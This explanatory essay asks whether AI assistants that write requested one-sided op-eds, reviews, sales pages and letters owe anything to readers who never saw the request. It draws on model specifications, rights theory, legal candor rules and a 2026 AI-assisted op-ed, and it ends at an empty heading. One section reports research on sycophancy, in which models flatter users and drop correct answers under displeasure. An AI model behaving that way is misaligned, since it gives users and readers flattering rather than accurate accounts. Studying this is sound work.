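# One-sided writing by AI for readers who did not ask for it

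## What the user asks for and what the reader sees

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to write deliberately one-sided texts for others to read, including opinion pieces, product reviews, advertising and letters to politicians. The user knows that the text leaves things out because they asked for one side, but its readers may not. Whether the assistant owes those readers anything is a fairly new question in the ethics of communication, and the developers' own rules touch on it.

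Suppose a resident of a growing city wants the council to cap new buildings at three stories, and she asks an AI assistant for the strongest case for the cap, with nothing from the other side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a very similar request as a worked example. OpenAI approves a reply that praises the "human scale and livability" of low-rise cities and the bonds they foster between neighbors. It rejects a reply that refuses to help because height limits could keep a city from growing sustainably and put more people in cars. Someone who saw only the approved reply would not learn about these objections from it.

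The resident likes the draft and changes a sentence or two. She deletes the assistant's closing offer to write the opposing case as well, then sends the piece to the local paper, which prints it under her name. A man who rents an apartment nearby reads it. He sees the argument and her name, but not what she asked the assistant to write. If he had asked the same assistant whether the city should cap building heights, it would probably have given him both sides.

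He would have got both sides because of how developers build these systems. An AI assistant is a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations, and that its developer has trained further to converse. The developer usually wants its replies on disputed questions to be even-handed. OpenAI makes balance the default, and its sample answer on whether to tax the wealthy more gives public revenue and fairness as reasons for, and discouraged investment and capital flight as reasons against. But a user can switch this default off by saying so, as the resident did when she asked for one side only.

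The *user* is the person who asks the assistant for a text, here the resident. The *reader* is a person who sees the text later and took no part in the request, here the tenant. The resident isn't a reader in this sense, even though she reads the draft first. Her instruction to argue only for the cap is the *framing*, and it is in the conversation, which the tenant can't see. A *one-sided text* gives the case for one position and leaves out or plays down the case against. The op-ed could be one-sided even if every sentence in it were true and the cap were a good idea.

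*Candor* means telling someone what one believes, including the considerations that count against it. A seller who tells a buyer that the roof is new without mentioning the damp in the cellar hasn't lied, but hasn't been candid either. The term can be applied to an AI assistant without settling whether language models believe anything. An assistant's candid answer is roughly the one it would give a user who asked directly what the evidence supports.

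A *waiver* is the act of giving up something you are owed, as when a lender tells a friend to forget about the twenty dollars. People also waive candor. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of the character and conduct it wants from its model, describes a patient who wants to explore a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Because the odds concern the patient, the patient may decline to hear them.

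### One-sided without being asked

Assistants also lean to one side when nobody has told them to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a sycophantic model as one that agrees with users, flatters them and avoids challenging their views even where criticism would be more useful. Suppose the resident had told the assistant she thought the city needed a three-story cap, asked what it made of the idea, and got back only reasons why she was right. That would be sycophancy even if the reply matched the op-ed line for line, because she would have wanted an assessment and would now believe she had one.

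The behavior is easiest to detect when a question has a right answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a model on factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answer was wrong, and counted how often it gave up a correct answer. The eleven challenges varied in force and included "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They expressed displeasure but offered no new fact or argument. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement on medical and mathematical queries that found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases, and a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7%. So models of that time often gave way to the user, but in most of those cases they did not abandon a correct answer.

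The standard explanation is training. Developers have people compare replies, then train the model toward the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people like to hear that they are right, the model learns to tell them so. Perez and colleagues introduced the idea of sycophancy in 2022 as a bias that comes from this training, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025). Sharma and colleagues then found it in five leading assistants across a range of writing tasks. They also found, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), that human raters showed some tendency to favor replies that matched a user's views over accurate ones.

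*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that explanation. It re-examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the widest margins often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human approval does push models toward agreement, but unevenly, and sometimes for good reason.

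"Sycophancy" is loosely defined. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* mentions work that counts a search system as sycophantic when it favors material that fits the slant of the query. This comes close to calling the system sycophantic for doing what the user wanted. For requests like the resident's, though, OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec makes a usable distinction. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they want to hear.

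The distinction between sycophancy and requested one-sided writing protects the user. A sycophantic reply deprives her of candor she never agreed to give up, but she loses nothing she wanted when the assistant writes the op-ed she ordered. The tenant reading it can't tell the two cases apart. He would see the same article if the assistant had flattered her into thinking the cap had no drawbacks and she had printed its reply in good faith. A developer could also eliminate sycophancy without changing the op-ed she asked for.

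### What the request settles

The resident's request seems to make the one-sided text fair to her. She knows why it is one-sided, because she asked for it to be, and she can ask for the other side in her next message. If the assistant owed her a balanced answer, she has released it from that obligation.

Anthropic reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of assertion. A sincere assertion is a claim, made in one's own voice, that something is true. A performative assertion is one that "both speakers know" does not directly express the speaker's views. Anthropic applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so a model that writes a persuasive essay on request is not lying, though it might add a caveat that the essay doesn't give its considered view. Anthropic similarly allows a model to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything,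 because the context makes clear that the model is answering within the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask whether the model thinks tarot works.

All of this works because the user and the assistant share a conversation. The "both" in Anthropic's test refers to them, not to the tenant. He reads the piece in a newspaper, without the context that would make its framing clear, and he can't ask follow-up questions. Any caveat the assistant added went to the resident, who had good reason to cut it before she sent the piece off.

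The assistant may not know that the reader exists. OpenAI observes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or "downstream use" of the text. The resident might have opposed the cap and wanted the best case for it so she could practice answering it before a public meeting. Her request could have been word for word the same, but no one else would have read the result. OpenAI also explains there that it wants departures from objectivity to rest on explicit instructions because an instruction keeps the shift "transparent and legible", though this is true only for people who can see the instruction.

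None of this shows that anybody has wronged the tenant. Maybe only the resident is speaking to him, and the assistant owes him nothing. Maybe he knows what an op-ed is and reads it as one. Or maybe he had a right to candor that she couldn't waive for him. We can't tell from her request which of these is true, because he had no part in it.

### Four cases

How much the answer matters depends on what the user asked for, because an op-ed, a product review, a sales page and a letter to an official put their readers in different positions.

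The resident's piece is an op-ed, a signed opinion article by someone outside the newspaper's staff. Its readers are local people, some of whom will vote on the council or speak at a hearing. They take the article as a neighbor's opinion and expect it to have a side, but they probably also assume that the neighbor looked into the question before choosing that side. The main risk to them is that they will judge a public matter badly. The tenant may come to support a rule that raises his own rent without having seen the argument that it would. An opponent might reply in next week's paper, but the tenant would see the reply only if he read that issue too.

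For the review, imagine a man who has bought a blender and likes it, except that the motor cuts out when it gets hot. He tells the assistant all this, asks for an enthusiastic review that mentions only the good points, and posts the result on the shop's website with five stars. His readers are shoppers who will spend a few minutes choosing between this blender and two others. They take a review to be a customer's report of what happened when he used the thing, faults included. Indeed they have gone to the reviews because they don't expect the manufacturer to list the faults. They stand to lose the price of a blender. With a space heater or a child's car seat, the missing sentence could cost a good deal more. (This man does own the blender and does like it. A glowing review from somebody who never touched one raises a further problem, since then the experience itself is made up.)

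A woman who sells a herbal sleep remedy online asks an AI for a sales page that will get visitors to buy it. Her readers sleep badly, some badly enough to try almost anything. They know the page is meant to sell, so they will doubt a promise of the best night's sleep of their lives. They are less likely to doubt what is presented as plain fact, such as the ingredients or the refund terms, and they can't correct for a warning that was left out. If the remedy mixes badly with a common medicine and the page omits this, readers who take both could harm their health. More often, readers risk losing some money and a few weeks in which they might have seen a doctor.

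The letter comes from a shop owner whose city plans a bus lane that would remove the parking outside her door. She asks the assistant for the most persuasive letter it can write to the transport official in charge. She mentions that half her customers arrive by bus and tells it to leave that out. Perhaps only the official and whoever sorts the mail will read the letter. They will know she isn't neutral, but they will take it as an account of the street from someone who is there every day, and as a sign that she cared enough to sit down and write. They can also write back with questions or ask other people, which puts them in a better position than the tenant or the shoppers. The official could still end up with a wrong picture of who uses the street, and that mistake would mostly hurt the bus riders, who will never see the letter.

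## Whether a user can waive candor on a reader's behalf

The resident who ordered the op-ed on building heights can give up her own claim to a balanced answer. Here is an argument that she can't give up the tenant's:

1. Writers owe candor to the people who rely on what they write.
2. Only the person to whom a writer owes candor, or someone that person has authorized, can release the writer from it.
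3. The tenant has released nobody, and has authorized nobody to do it for him.

If all three premises are true, her request frees the assistant from owing candor to her and leaves any duty to him where it was. (One reply is that only the resident addresses the tenant, so the assistant owes him nothing to begin with. "Writer" can stand here for whichever of them has the duty.)

### How a waiver works

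Much of what philosophers say about waivers goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who held that a familiar right, such as the right to own a house, consists of simpler parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights lists four: the claim, the privilege, the power and the immunity.

The twenty-dollar loan contains all four. The lender has a *claim* that her friend pay her, which is the same thing as his duty to pay. If she tells him to forget about it, the duty ends and he has a *privilege*, meaning he may keep the money without wronging her. Her ability to end the duty is a *power*. She also has an *immunity*, because nobody else can cancel the debt. If her brother tells the friend to forget about it, the friend still owes her the money.

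A person can waive only her own claims. Duties are owed to particular people, so two duties can have the same content and still be separate. If a man borrows twenty dollars from each of two brothers and one forgives the debt, he still owes the other. Similarly, an assistant might owe a fair account of building heights both to the resident who asks for a one-sided piece and to the tenant who reads it. The resident can release the assistant from its duty to her, but not from any duty to the tenant. This doesn't show that the assistant owes the tenant anything, only that the resident's request wouldn't cancel such a duty if it existed.

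Hohfeld was writing about law, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* says his analysis is by far the most widely followed. It applies well enough to morality here, since people release one another from promises in much the same way. It fits less well if candor is a duty to the public at large, like the duty not to litter. In that case, neither the resident nor any single reader could waive it.

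### Permission and information

The resident's request gives the assistant permission to leave things out, and it also means that she knows the draft does so. Permission and information usually go together, but either can exist without the other. A patient in a drug trial gives permission without having the information when she agrees to take a pill that may be a dummy and doesn't learn which kind she got until the trial is over. Someone who picks up a leaflet marked "paid for by the bus company" knows who paid for it but hasn't agreed to anything.

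Knowing what was asked for protects people much more than giving permission does. If the tenant knew what the resident had asked for, he could discount the article or look for the case against the cap, and he would end up nearly as well placed as if the article had been candid. If he gave permission without knowing this, he might have no right to complain, but he would be just as wrong about the cap.

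Suppose a reader belongs to a neighborhood association and has told its secretary to commission whatever campaign material she likes, for members as well as outsiders. If one person can ever give permission on another's behalf, the secretary can do so here. Months later, he reads an article on the cap in the newsletter, by someone he has never heard of. He can't tell from the article that the secretary commissioned it or that she asked for only one side, so he doesn't know what he is reading, even though he gave permission for it.

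The resident may not have the authority to waive candor on the tenant's behalf. Even if she does, she would still have to tell him that the article is deliberately one-sided, because the article she sends to the newspaper doesn't include that context. Anthropic's test for a performative assertion also depends on knowledge rather than permission, since both speakers must know that the assertion doesn't directly express the views of the one making it.

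### Do writers owe readers the other side?

An obvious objection to the premise that writers owe readers candor is that readers have a right not to be deceived but may have no right to balance. Someone who writes to the paper in favor of a new library doesn't wrong anybody by leaving out its cost.

Even the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a strict critic of lying, accepts part of this. Shiffrin argued in *Speech Matters* (2014) that lies are wrong even when they deceive nobody, because they damage people's means of letting each other know what they think. But in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), Shiffrin denies that "we owe all our thoughts to others", because people need privacy and control over what they reveal. To judge whether someone has lied, we need only compare what they said with what they believe. Deception is harder to judge, because it can also involve silence, omissions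 and how an audience will foreseeably take the words. When a listener ends up with a false belief, the fault may lie with the speaker, the listener or both.

In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, Shiffrin (2019) argues that philosophers should pay attention to negligent deception, where the speaker doesn't mean to mislead but is careless about what others will come to believe. Whether such carelessness is wrong depends on the relationship between the two people and how much one relies on the other to get things right.

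That helps to separate the op-ed from the blender review. The tenant who finishes the article thinking that the cap has no drawbacks has drawn a conclusion the article didn't state, on a public question he can look into elsewhere. A shopper who sees five stars and no complaints will conclude that the motor works. She read the reviews for that kind of information, and the reviewer knew that the motor cuts out. He owed her a sentence about the fault in a way that the resident may not have owed the tenant a paragraph on rents.

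The objection therefore shows that writers have no general duty to present both sides. They still have a duty not to mislead, which will sometimes require including the other side, depending on what readers rely on the writer for.

### Can anybody else release the writer?

People sometimes waive candor on someone else's behalf. A patient can name a sister to decide what the doctors tell him, and parents can decide what a small child hears about an illness in the family. The sister's authority comes from the patient, and the parents' comes from their duty to look after the child. The resident has no such authority over the tenant, and their interests conflict on this question.

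The newspaper's editor is a better candidate to waive candor on readers' behalf. Readers choose a paper partly for its editor's judgment, and the editor can decide that the opinion page will carry one-sided pieces. But the editor hasn't seen the resident's request either, so can accept for readers only what is visible on the page. The transport official who gets the shop owner's letter could invite everyone on the street to send in only their own side. That would be a valid waiver because the official is the reader, but it would be sensible only if the bus riders were also invited to write.

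Another reply is that the tenant would agree if asked. Surgeons rely on this hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, who can't answer and may die if they wait. But a newspaper could easily tell a reader what he needs to know in a line under the byline and let him decide whether to read on, so guessing what he would have agreed to is a poor substitute.

Hypothetical consent is more useful for judging a whole practice. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok asked people who want to deceive to defend their conduct publicly before reasonable people, including those who would be deceived. The University of Arkansas' *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* describes a version that counselors use, in which they look for a truthful alternative, weigh the moral arguments for and against the lie, and then ask how the public would react if it knew. According to infed's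 *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, so an op-ed made of true sentences contains no lies. But her demand for publicity also applies to practices that mislead by other means. Unmarked police cars pass this test because a community can debate them openly and tell drivers about them, and they will still catch people speeding.

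One-sided op-eds do well on this test. The newspaper could print a weekly note saying that its contributors argue for one side, sometimes with the help of AI, and the page would lose very little. The blender review does badly because it works only as long as readers don't know how people write such reviews. If the shop announced that reviewers were free to hide faults they knew about, shoppers would have no reason to read the reviews.

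Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, proposes a stricter test in *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), a study of lawyers, politicians and others whose jobs set them against somebody. He asks whether each person harmed by a practice could reasonably accept it. Showing that the total benefits outweigh the total harms isn't enough. If the tenant complains that the op-ed persuaded him to support a rule that raised his rent, telling him that lively opinion pages are good for the city doesn't answer his complaint. He needs a reason that holds for someone in his position, such as that he too can publish his case and expects others to let him make it.

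Perhaps the reader could reasonably accept the practice. If so, the op-ed wouldn't wrong him, because the practice would be fair to him. It would be just as fair if the resident had written every word herself without asking an assistant. Her request doesn't help justify the practice to him, and it doesn't count as his consent.

### Readers who expect one side

The easiest premise to doubt is that the tenant has released nobody from candor. He chose to read the opinion page and knows what opinion pages are like, just as readers of advertisements know that the seller wants their money. Such readers have arguably accepted one-sidedness in advance.

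A campaign strategist who smears an opponent may well be right that voters expect deception, but Applbaum warns that this doesn't mean they consent to it. People who live on a street with many burglaries expect burglaries, but they don't consent to them. According to College of Charleston lecture notes on *Deceptive Advertising* by the business ethicist John McCall, he similarly argues that everyone would have to agree to deception in advertising, not just expect it. Saying that buyers should be more careful doesn't excuse the deception either, since a car dealer who turns back an odometer does wrong even if the buyer could have checked.

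But unlike a burglary victim, a reader may want a one-sided argument, and can turn the page if he doesn't. The tenant has come much closer to consenting than the voter has, though only to a neighbor putting her own case and skipping the objections. He wouldn't have accepted invented figures for sunlight on the sidewalks, however well he knew what an op-ed was. The visitor to the sleep remedy page has accepted boasting, but it would be strange to say that she has also accepted the omission of a dangerous drug interaction.

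Applbaum is skeptical of tacit consent, which people supposedly give by taking part, because it either fails to justify sharp tactics or needs conditions that real institutions seldom meet. Applbaum finds the principle of fair play more promising. It holds that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme must bear their share of its burdens. This principle suits an opinion page quite well, since readers can also write for the page and accept one another's one-sidedness in return for the chance to be one-sided themselves. It doesn't suit the sleep remedy, because the buyer can't mislead the seller in return.

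Shiffrin's account of suspended contexts explains why some one-sided or even false statements are harmless. We normally presume that people mean what they say. In a *justified suspended context*, there is "a normatively justified reason" to set that presumption aside (*Speech Matters*, quoted in Simpson's 2015 review). For example, everyone understands that a dinner guest who calls the soup delicious is mainly being kind. A guest who really wants to know about the soup can ask again in a way that makes this clear. The suspension is justified only if it serves some good purpose and the people involved can see that it is in force. It isn't enough that listeners have learned to be suspicious.

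These contexts also have limits, since the suspension covers only what the reason for it justifies. In Shiffrin's view, someone hiding a friend may speak falsely to a murderer at the door about where the friend is, because telling the truth would mean helping with the crime. According to Simpson, Shiffrin doesn't think this permits an elaborate deceptive story.

The resident's conversation with the assistant fits this description, since there is a good reason for the draft and both sides know what it is. The newspaper is different because contributors to an opinion page are supposed to mean what they write, so readers have set aside only the expectation of hearing both sides. *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?* (2019) doubts that Shiffrin's framework suits institutions at all. Newspapers do present a difficulty for it, because the editor, the contributor and the reader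 may each have a different idea of what the opinion page is for.

Simpson thinks that Shiffrin makes too much depend on truthfulness. It might be better to say that people have reasons not to mislead others, and that stronger reasons can outweigh them. On that view, the value of helping people argue for what they want could outweigh the tenant's claim, but the resident still wouldn't have waived it.

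Readers of advertisements expect a sales pitch, but lawmakers in the United States have also not treated that expectation as consent to whatever the pitch contains. In *Deceptive Advertising and Taking Responsibility for Others* (2018), Shiffrin notes that the law sometimes holds advertisers responsible for consumers' mistakes, and she defends this as a division of moral labor. Shoppers who can trust food labels can spend their time on things other than checking them. The law can restrict even true statements on these grounds.

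### What lawyers may leave out

Lawyers write one-sided text on request, and the usual defense of this might seem to work for AI assistants too. Each side argues its own case, and a judge who hears both is better placed to decide than one who hears a single advocate try to be fair. Daniel Markovits, in *A Modern Legal Ethics*, traces lawyers' partisanship to this division of labor between lawyer and judge, and argues that it leads them to lie and cheat. Zipursky (2010), in a review of the book, objects to treating a lack of candor as lying. Freedman's *In Praise of Overzealous Representation* (2006) concludes that a lawyer can sometimes ethically make a false statement of fact to a court.

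Applbaum argues that having a professional role doesn't in itself give someone permission to do what would otherwise be wrong. A client's wishes can't oblige a professional to do something that would be wrong if the professional did it for himself. Neither can the professional's promise to carry them out, because "a promise to wrong another has no moral force". If we replace the client with a user and the professional with an assistant, this is very close to the argument about the tenant. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the first generation of philosophers to write about legal ethics tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers still have to justify their conduct in ordinary moral terms, but a later generation took a different view.

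Applbaum (1998) argues in *Are Lawyers Liars?* that misleading someone is still misleading them when a lawyer calls it "zealous advocacy." He finds this kind of renaming in the American Bar Association's model rules, on which states base their own. The rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to an outsider, but the official comment says that estimates of price in a negotiation ordinarily don't count as statements of that kind. "Why then, we might ask," Applbaum writes, "does anyone waste breath making such statements?" *I'm Not, Not Lying to You* (University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2021) reads the same comment more leniently, suggesting that if circumstances can settle whether a statement is one of fact, perhaps they can also settle whether it is false. That would depend largely on what the other person understands. An experienced buyer won't take "I couldn't go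 below $300,000" literally, but a first-time buyer might.

The resident's draft is a performative assertion as long as it stays in the conversation. Once the newspaper prints it, it is also a neighbor's public claim about what the city should do, even though it was written as a performative assertion.

Lawyers in court must be more candid than the usual defense suggests. According to the comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer needn't give a "disinterested exposition of the law", but some failures to disclose amount to misrepresentation. Lawyers in Texas must point out directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has missed it, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *III. Advocate*. The Kansas 30th Judicial District's *Rule 3.3* requires lawyers who assert something on their own knowledge to know that it is true, or to believe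 so after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

A lawyer's duty of candor is greater when no opponent is present. In an *ex parte* hearing, such as an urgent request for a restraining order, the judge hears from only one side. According to the comment from the North Dakota Courts, advocates can normally present one side because the other party will present the other, but here nobody will. The model rule quoted in *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* therefore requires the lawyer to tell the judge every material fact that would help the judge make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse".

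These rules undermine the lawyer analogy as a defense of one-sided writing by an assistant. A client gives a lawyer a reason to argue for one side, but the courts, which adopt the rules, give the lawyer permission to do so before a judge. Courts accept one-sided briefs, except in hearings where the judge would have nothing else to rely on. Having the client sign a filing doesn't free the lawyer from the duty of candor either. *Persuasion Through Candor* reports that Colorado lets lawyers draft appeals for people who represent themselves only if the filing names the lawyer, and that a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, has called the duty of candor "particularly significant" for ghostwritten filings.

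The tenant is like the judge in an *ex parte* hearing in that he has one article in front of him and no reply to it. Unlike the judge, he doesn't have to decide that afternoon, and he can look things up. A shopper with two minutes to choose a blender is closer to the judge's position, though much less is at stake.

### The same words for different readers

Suppose a drug company's lawyer asks an assistant for a brief arguing that the company's painkiller doesn't damage the liver. The brief cites four studies that found no damage and leaves out a fifth that found damage. The judge sees from the cover whom the lawyer represents, and the patients suing the company have their own lawyer, whose brief discusses the fifth study. The judge has accepted that each lawyer argues only one side and knows how to read such a brief, so it misleads nobody.

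A year later, someone removes the cover and pastes the text into an online encyclopedia as the entry on the painkiller. A woman with liver disease looks it up. She expects an encyclopedia to tell her about the fifth study, and there is no opposing entry to mention it. The request and the text are the same, but she has a complaint that the judge didn't have. Most of the blame belongs to the person who moved the text, since the lawyer had no reason to expect it. It would be different if the lawyer had told the assistant that the text was also meant for the encyclopedia, because the assistant would then have known about a reader whom the court's permission doesn't cover.

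Suppose a student draws the side against jury trials for a practice debate. She asks an assistant for a speech and delivers it to her teammates and coach. A classmate then posts the text online as her real opinion. The people in the room knew that the practice was a suspended context in Shiffrin's sense, but the online readers don't, and they are mainly misled about what the student believes. Their willingness to read one-sided speeches doesn't solve this, because they accepted reading strong opinions and this isn't her opinion. One sentence saying that she drew her side by lot would correct the mistake.

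A similar sentence wouldn't fix the encyclopedia entry. If the entry began with a note that the text came from the company's lawyer, the woman would know to distrust it, but she still wouldn't know about the fifth study. Disclosing the framing is enough when readers would otherwise mistake what kind of text they have, but readers who depend on the text for facts also need the facts it leaves out.

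### What is left of the argument

The premise that writers owe readers candor is too strong. Writers owe readers a text that doesn't mislead them about its subject or about what kind of text it is. They owe readers the other side only when readers have to rely on them for it, as the woman with liver disease does.

The premise about who can give a release is much stronger. A reader can authorize someone else to give one, and courts have made rules under which they agree to read one-sided briefs. Bok's and Applbaum's tests can show that a practice is fair to readers who were never asked, but they don't give the user any power to waive what a writer owes those readers.

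Many readers have waived some candor, contrary to the premise that they have released nobody. The tenant has probably accepted that a neighbor's op-ed will argue for one side, so on that point the assistant may well owe him nothing. But he accepted this by choosing to read what he recognized as an op-ed, not because of the resident's request. The shopper accepted a customer's report but got an incomplete one. How often readers recognize what they are reading is a separate question, but when they don't, the user's knowledge can't substitute for theirs.

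## Who is speaking when an AI drafts and a person signs

Perhaps the tenant has no claim against the assistant, because it was the resident who spoke to him. Her name is on the article and she sent it to the paper, so if it misleads anyone, she misled them. On this view, the assistant is only a tool she used to write it, like her keyboard.

This is partly right. How far it goes depends on what we mean by speaking.

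### Goffman's three roles

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in his essay *Footing* (1979) that speaking involves three roles, which one person usually fills. The *animator* voices the words or puts them on paper. The *author* chooses the sentiments to express and how to phrase them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to it. A woman who tells her neighbor that his music is too loud is all three. But if a minister's aide writes a statement and a spokesman reads it out, the spokesman is the animator, the aide is the author and the minister is the principal.

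For the op-ed, the newspaper puts the words in front of the tenant, the assistant composed nearly all of them, and the resident is the principal because the article commits her to the height cap. She would contradict herself if she told the council next week that she has never cared about building heights, but the assistant can write the opposite article for somebody else an hour later without contradicting itself.

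So the resident is the one who tells the tenant that the city should cap its buildings. But the assistant may still have duties to the tenant, because authors can have duties to people they aren't addressing. Suppose an accountant knowingly prepares false accounts for a company director to sign. The accounts are the director's statement to investors, but the accountant has wronged the investors too, even if they never learn the accountant's name.

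### Tool, ghostwriter, proxy or speaker

The simplest way to deny that the assistant has such duties is to call it a tool. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that people engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat it as meaningful. They can still learn about the world from it, somewhat as scientists learn from an instrument. Similarly, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Monti describes chatbots as "linguistic machines" that perform well in conversation but lack communicative agency.

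If that is right, an assistant can't owe anybody anything. But people who make and use tools have duties to bystanders. A carmaker owes pedestrians working brakes, even though the pedestrians bought nothing. The assistant's "duties" to the tenant would then be shorthand for how its developer ought to build it, and we could ask almost all the same questions about the tenant.

Calling the assistant a tool also understates its part in the op-ed. Someone who uses a calculator has already decided what to add up, but the resident supplied only a topic and a side. The assistant chose livability and neighborly bonds as the reasons, which made it an author in Goffman's sense, unlike a keyboard.

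When an AI drafts and a person signs, the AI is speaking as a ghostwriter. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026) describes how politicians and executives have long signed op-eds that someone else wrote, usually after talking to the writer and with a right of final approval. The comparison suits the op-ed quite well, except that a human ghostwriter normally starts by finding out what the client thinks, while an AI assistant will write seven hundred words from a one-line request.

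*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two small studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of text an AI had generated for them, but didn't publicly name the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. So a person who signs an article drafted by AI may not regard it as her own.

Unlike a ghostwriter, a proxy speaks openly for someone else, with that person's authority. When a company's spokeswoman announces a recall, the company has announced it, even if no director saw her exact words. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014) that her words count as the company's because the people concerned accept her in that role. The resident didn't need a proxy, since she read the draft and sent it in herself. An AI agent would be closer to a proxy if the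 shop owner let it write and send letters about the bus lane without looking at them. It would then be making claims on her behalf that she had never seen.

Using a machine as a proxy leaves a gap in responsibility when something goes wrong. A spokeswoman who goes beyond her instructions, by contrast, can explain herself to the people she misled, and the company can fire her. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't fill this gap. The responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we have to either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of what can be responsible.

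Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can speak in its own right. Some hold that assertion is a practice with rules, so only someone whom others can hold to account can assert anything, and current models don't qualify. Others think that telling people things means giving them your word, which takes a kind of cooperation that models aren't capable of. A more generous proposal is that chatbots are at an early stage on the way to full assertion, since people also learn to assert by degrees.

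Even the generous proposal barely helps the tenant. If an assistant can assert things, it did so when it told the resident that her draft left out the case against the cap. In the op-ed it made only a performative assertion, and the newspaper presented the piece as her opinion. People can therefore agree that the resident is addressing the tenant, whether they think AI systems are speakers or tools like typewriters. They would still have to decide whether the assistant's help resembles the accountant's.

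### What a signer has to do

A name can appear under a text for many reasons. To take responsibility for a text that an assistant drafted, the signer has to hold the view it expresses, check its facts and answer for it afterwards.

When the resident signs, she has to believe that the city should adopt the cap. She doesn't need to have believed it the day before, since people often change their minds while writing. The student who was randomly assigned to argue against jury trials couldn't honestly sign her practice speech as an op-ed unless she had come to believe it.

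People can sincerely mean what an AI draft says and still neglect to check it. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, mentions a nonfiction book about AI by Steven Rosenbaum that contained fabricated quotations from real people, apparently because he used AI. Parts of a book review by Alex Preston in the *New York Times* were strikingly similar to another review of the same book, and Preston said that an AI tool had added them. Both writers may have meant every opinion they expressed. If the resident's draft contains a figure for lost sunlight, she has to find out where it comes from or take it out.

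Answering for the text means she replies to the tenant's questions, corrects mistakes, and doesn't blame the software for them. Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, thinks editors should know "who or what has done the writing" and make sure that the signer takes responsibility for every word.

A speech gives some assurance of this that an op-ed doesn't. Kennedy tolerates uncredited speechwriters because a politician at least has to deliver the speech, which makes her its animator as well as its principal, and she will probably think about it more as a result. The resident, however, could have pasted her draft into an email without reading it.

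### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On August 24, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, his former colleague, for intervening in the bond market to hold down the government's borrowing costs. Readers ran the article through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and one of them posted a result of 100 percent.

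NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* reports that when a reporter called, Druckenmiller said, "Of course I used AI." He compared it to using a calculator for math problems, denied that AI had written "the whole thing," and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he added. "It's my message."

Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s editorial page editor, defended him. Gigot said the *Journal* asks whether a contribution reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". The newspaper had known Druckenmiller for many years, and Gigot thought nobody could doubt that the opinion was really Druckenmiller's.

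Druckenmiller did most of what a signer has to do. He had spent decades in the markets he was writing about, and he answered for the article the day after it appeared. We have only his word that he turned down many of the AI's suggestions, but if he did, he must have read them with some care. We don't know whether he or anyone else checked the figures.

Gigot's tests don't cover that. An author can be credible and have an original argument while getting a number wrong. Standing is also largely a reason for readers to care what someone thinks. Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, points out that Druckenmiller's argument had long been the consensus on Wall Street, and was interesting only because he was making it. This makes originality hard to test, because a language model is also likely to supply the consensus view. Gigot could rely on a long acquaintance with Druckenmiller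 to settle whose view it was, but the editor of the resident's local paper has probably never heard of her.

Gigot has a stricter rule for his own staff than for outside contributors. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes a later column in which he writes that everything he and his colleagues publish must be original work, with no AI drafts, because readers need to know that "we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose". He argues that outside contributors aren't professional writers and that many prominent ones already employ speechwriters. He suspects that human staff helped Druckenmiller with earlier articles.

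In Goffman's terms, the *Journal* wants its outside contributors to be principals and its staff to be both principals and authors. This makes some sense because readers go to a columnist partly for the writing and to Druckenmiller for an investor's judgment. The *Financial Times* expects outsiders to be authors too. Earlier that month it had published a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, and it later added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Nothing in the note suggests that the argument wasn't Hausmann's.

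### Rules about who composed the text

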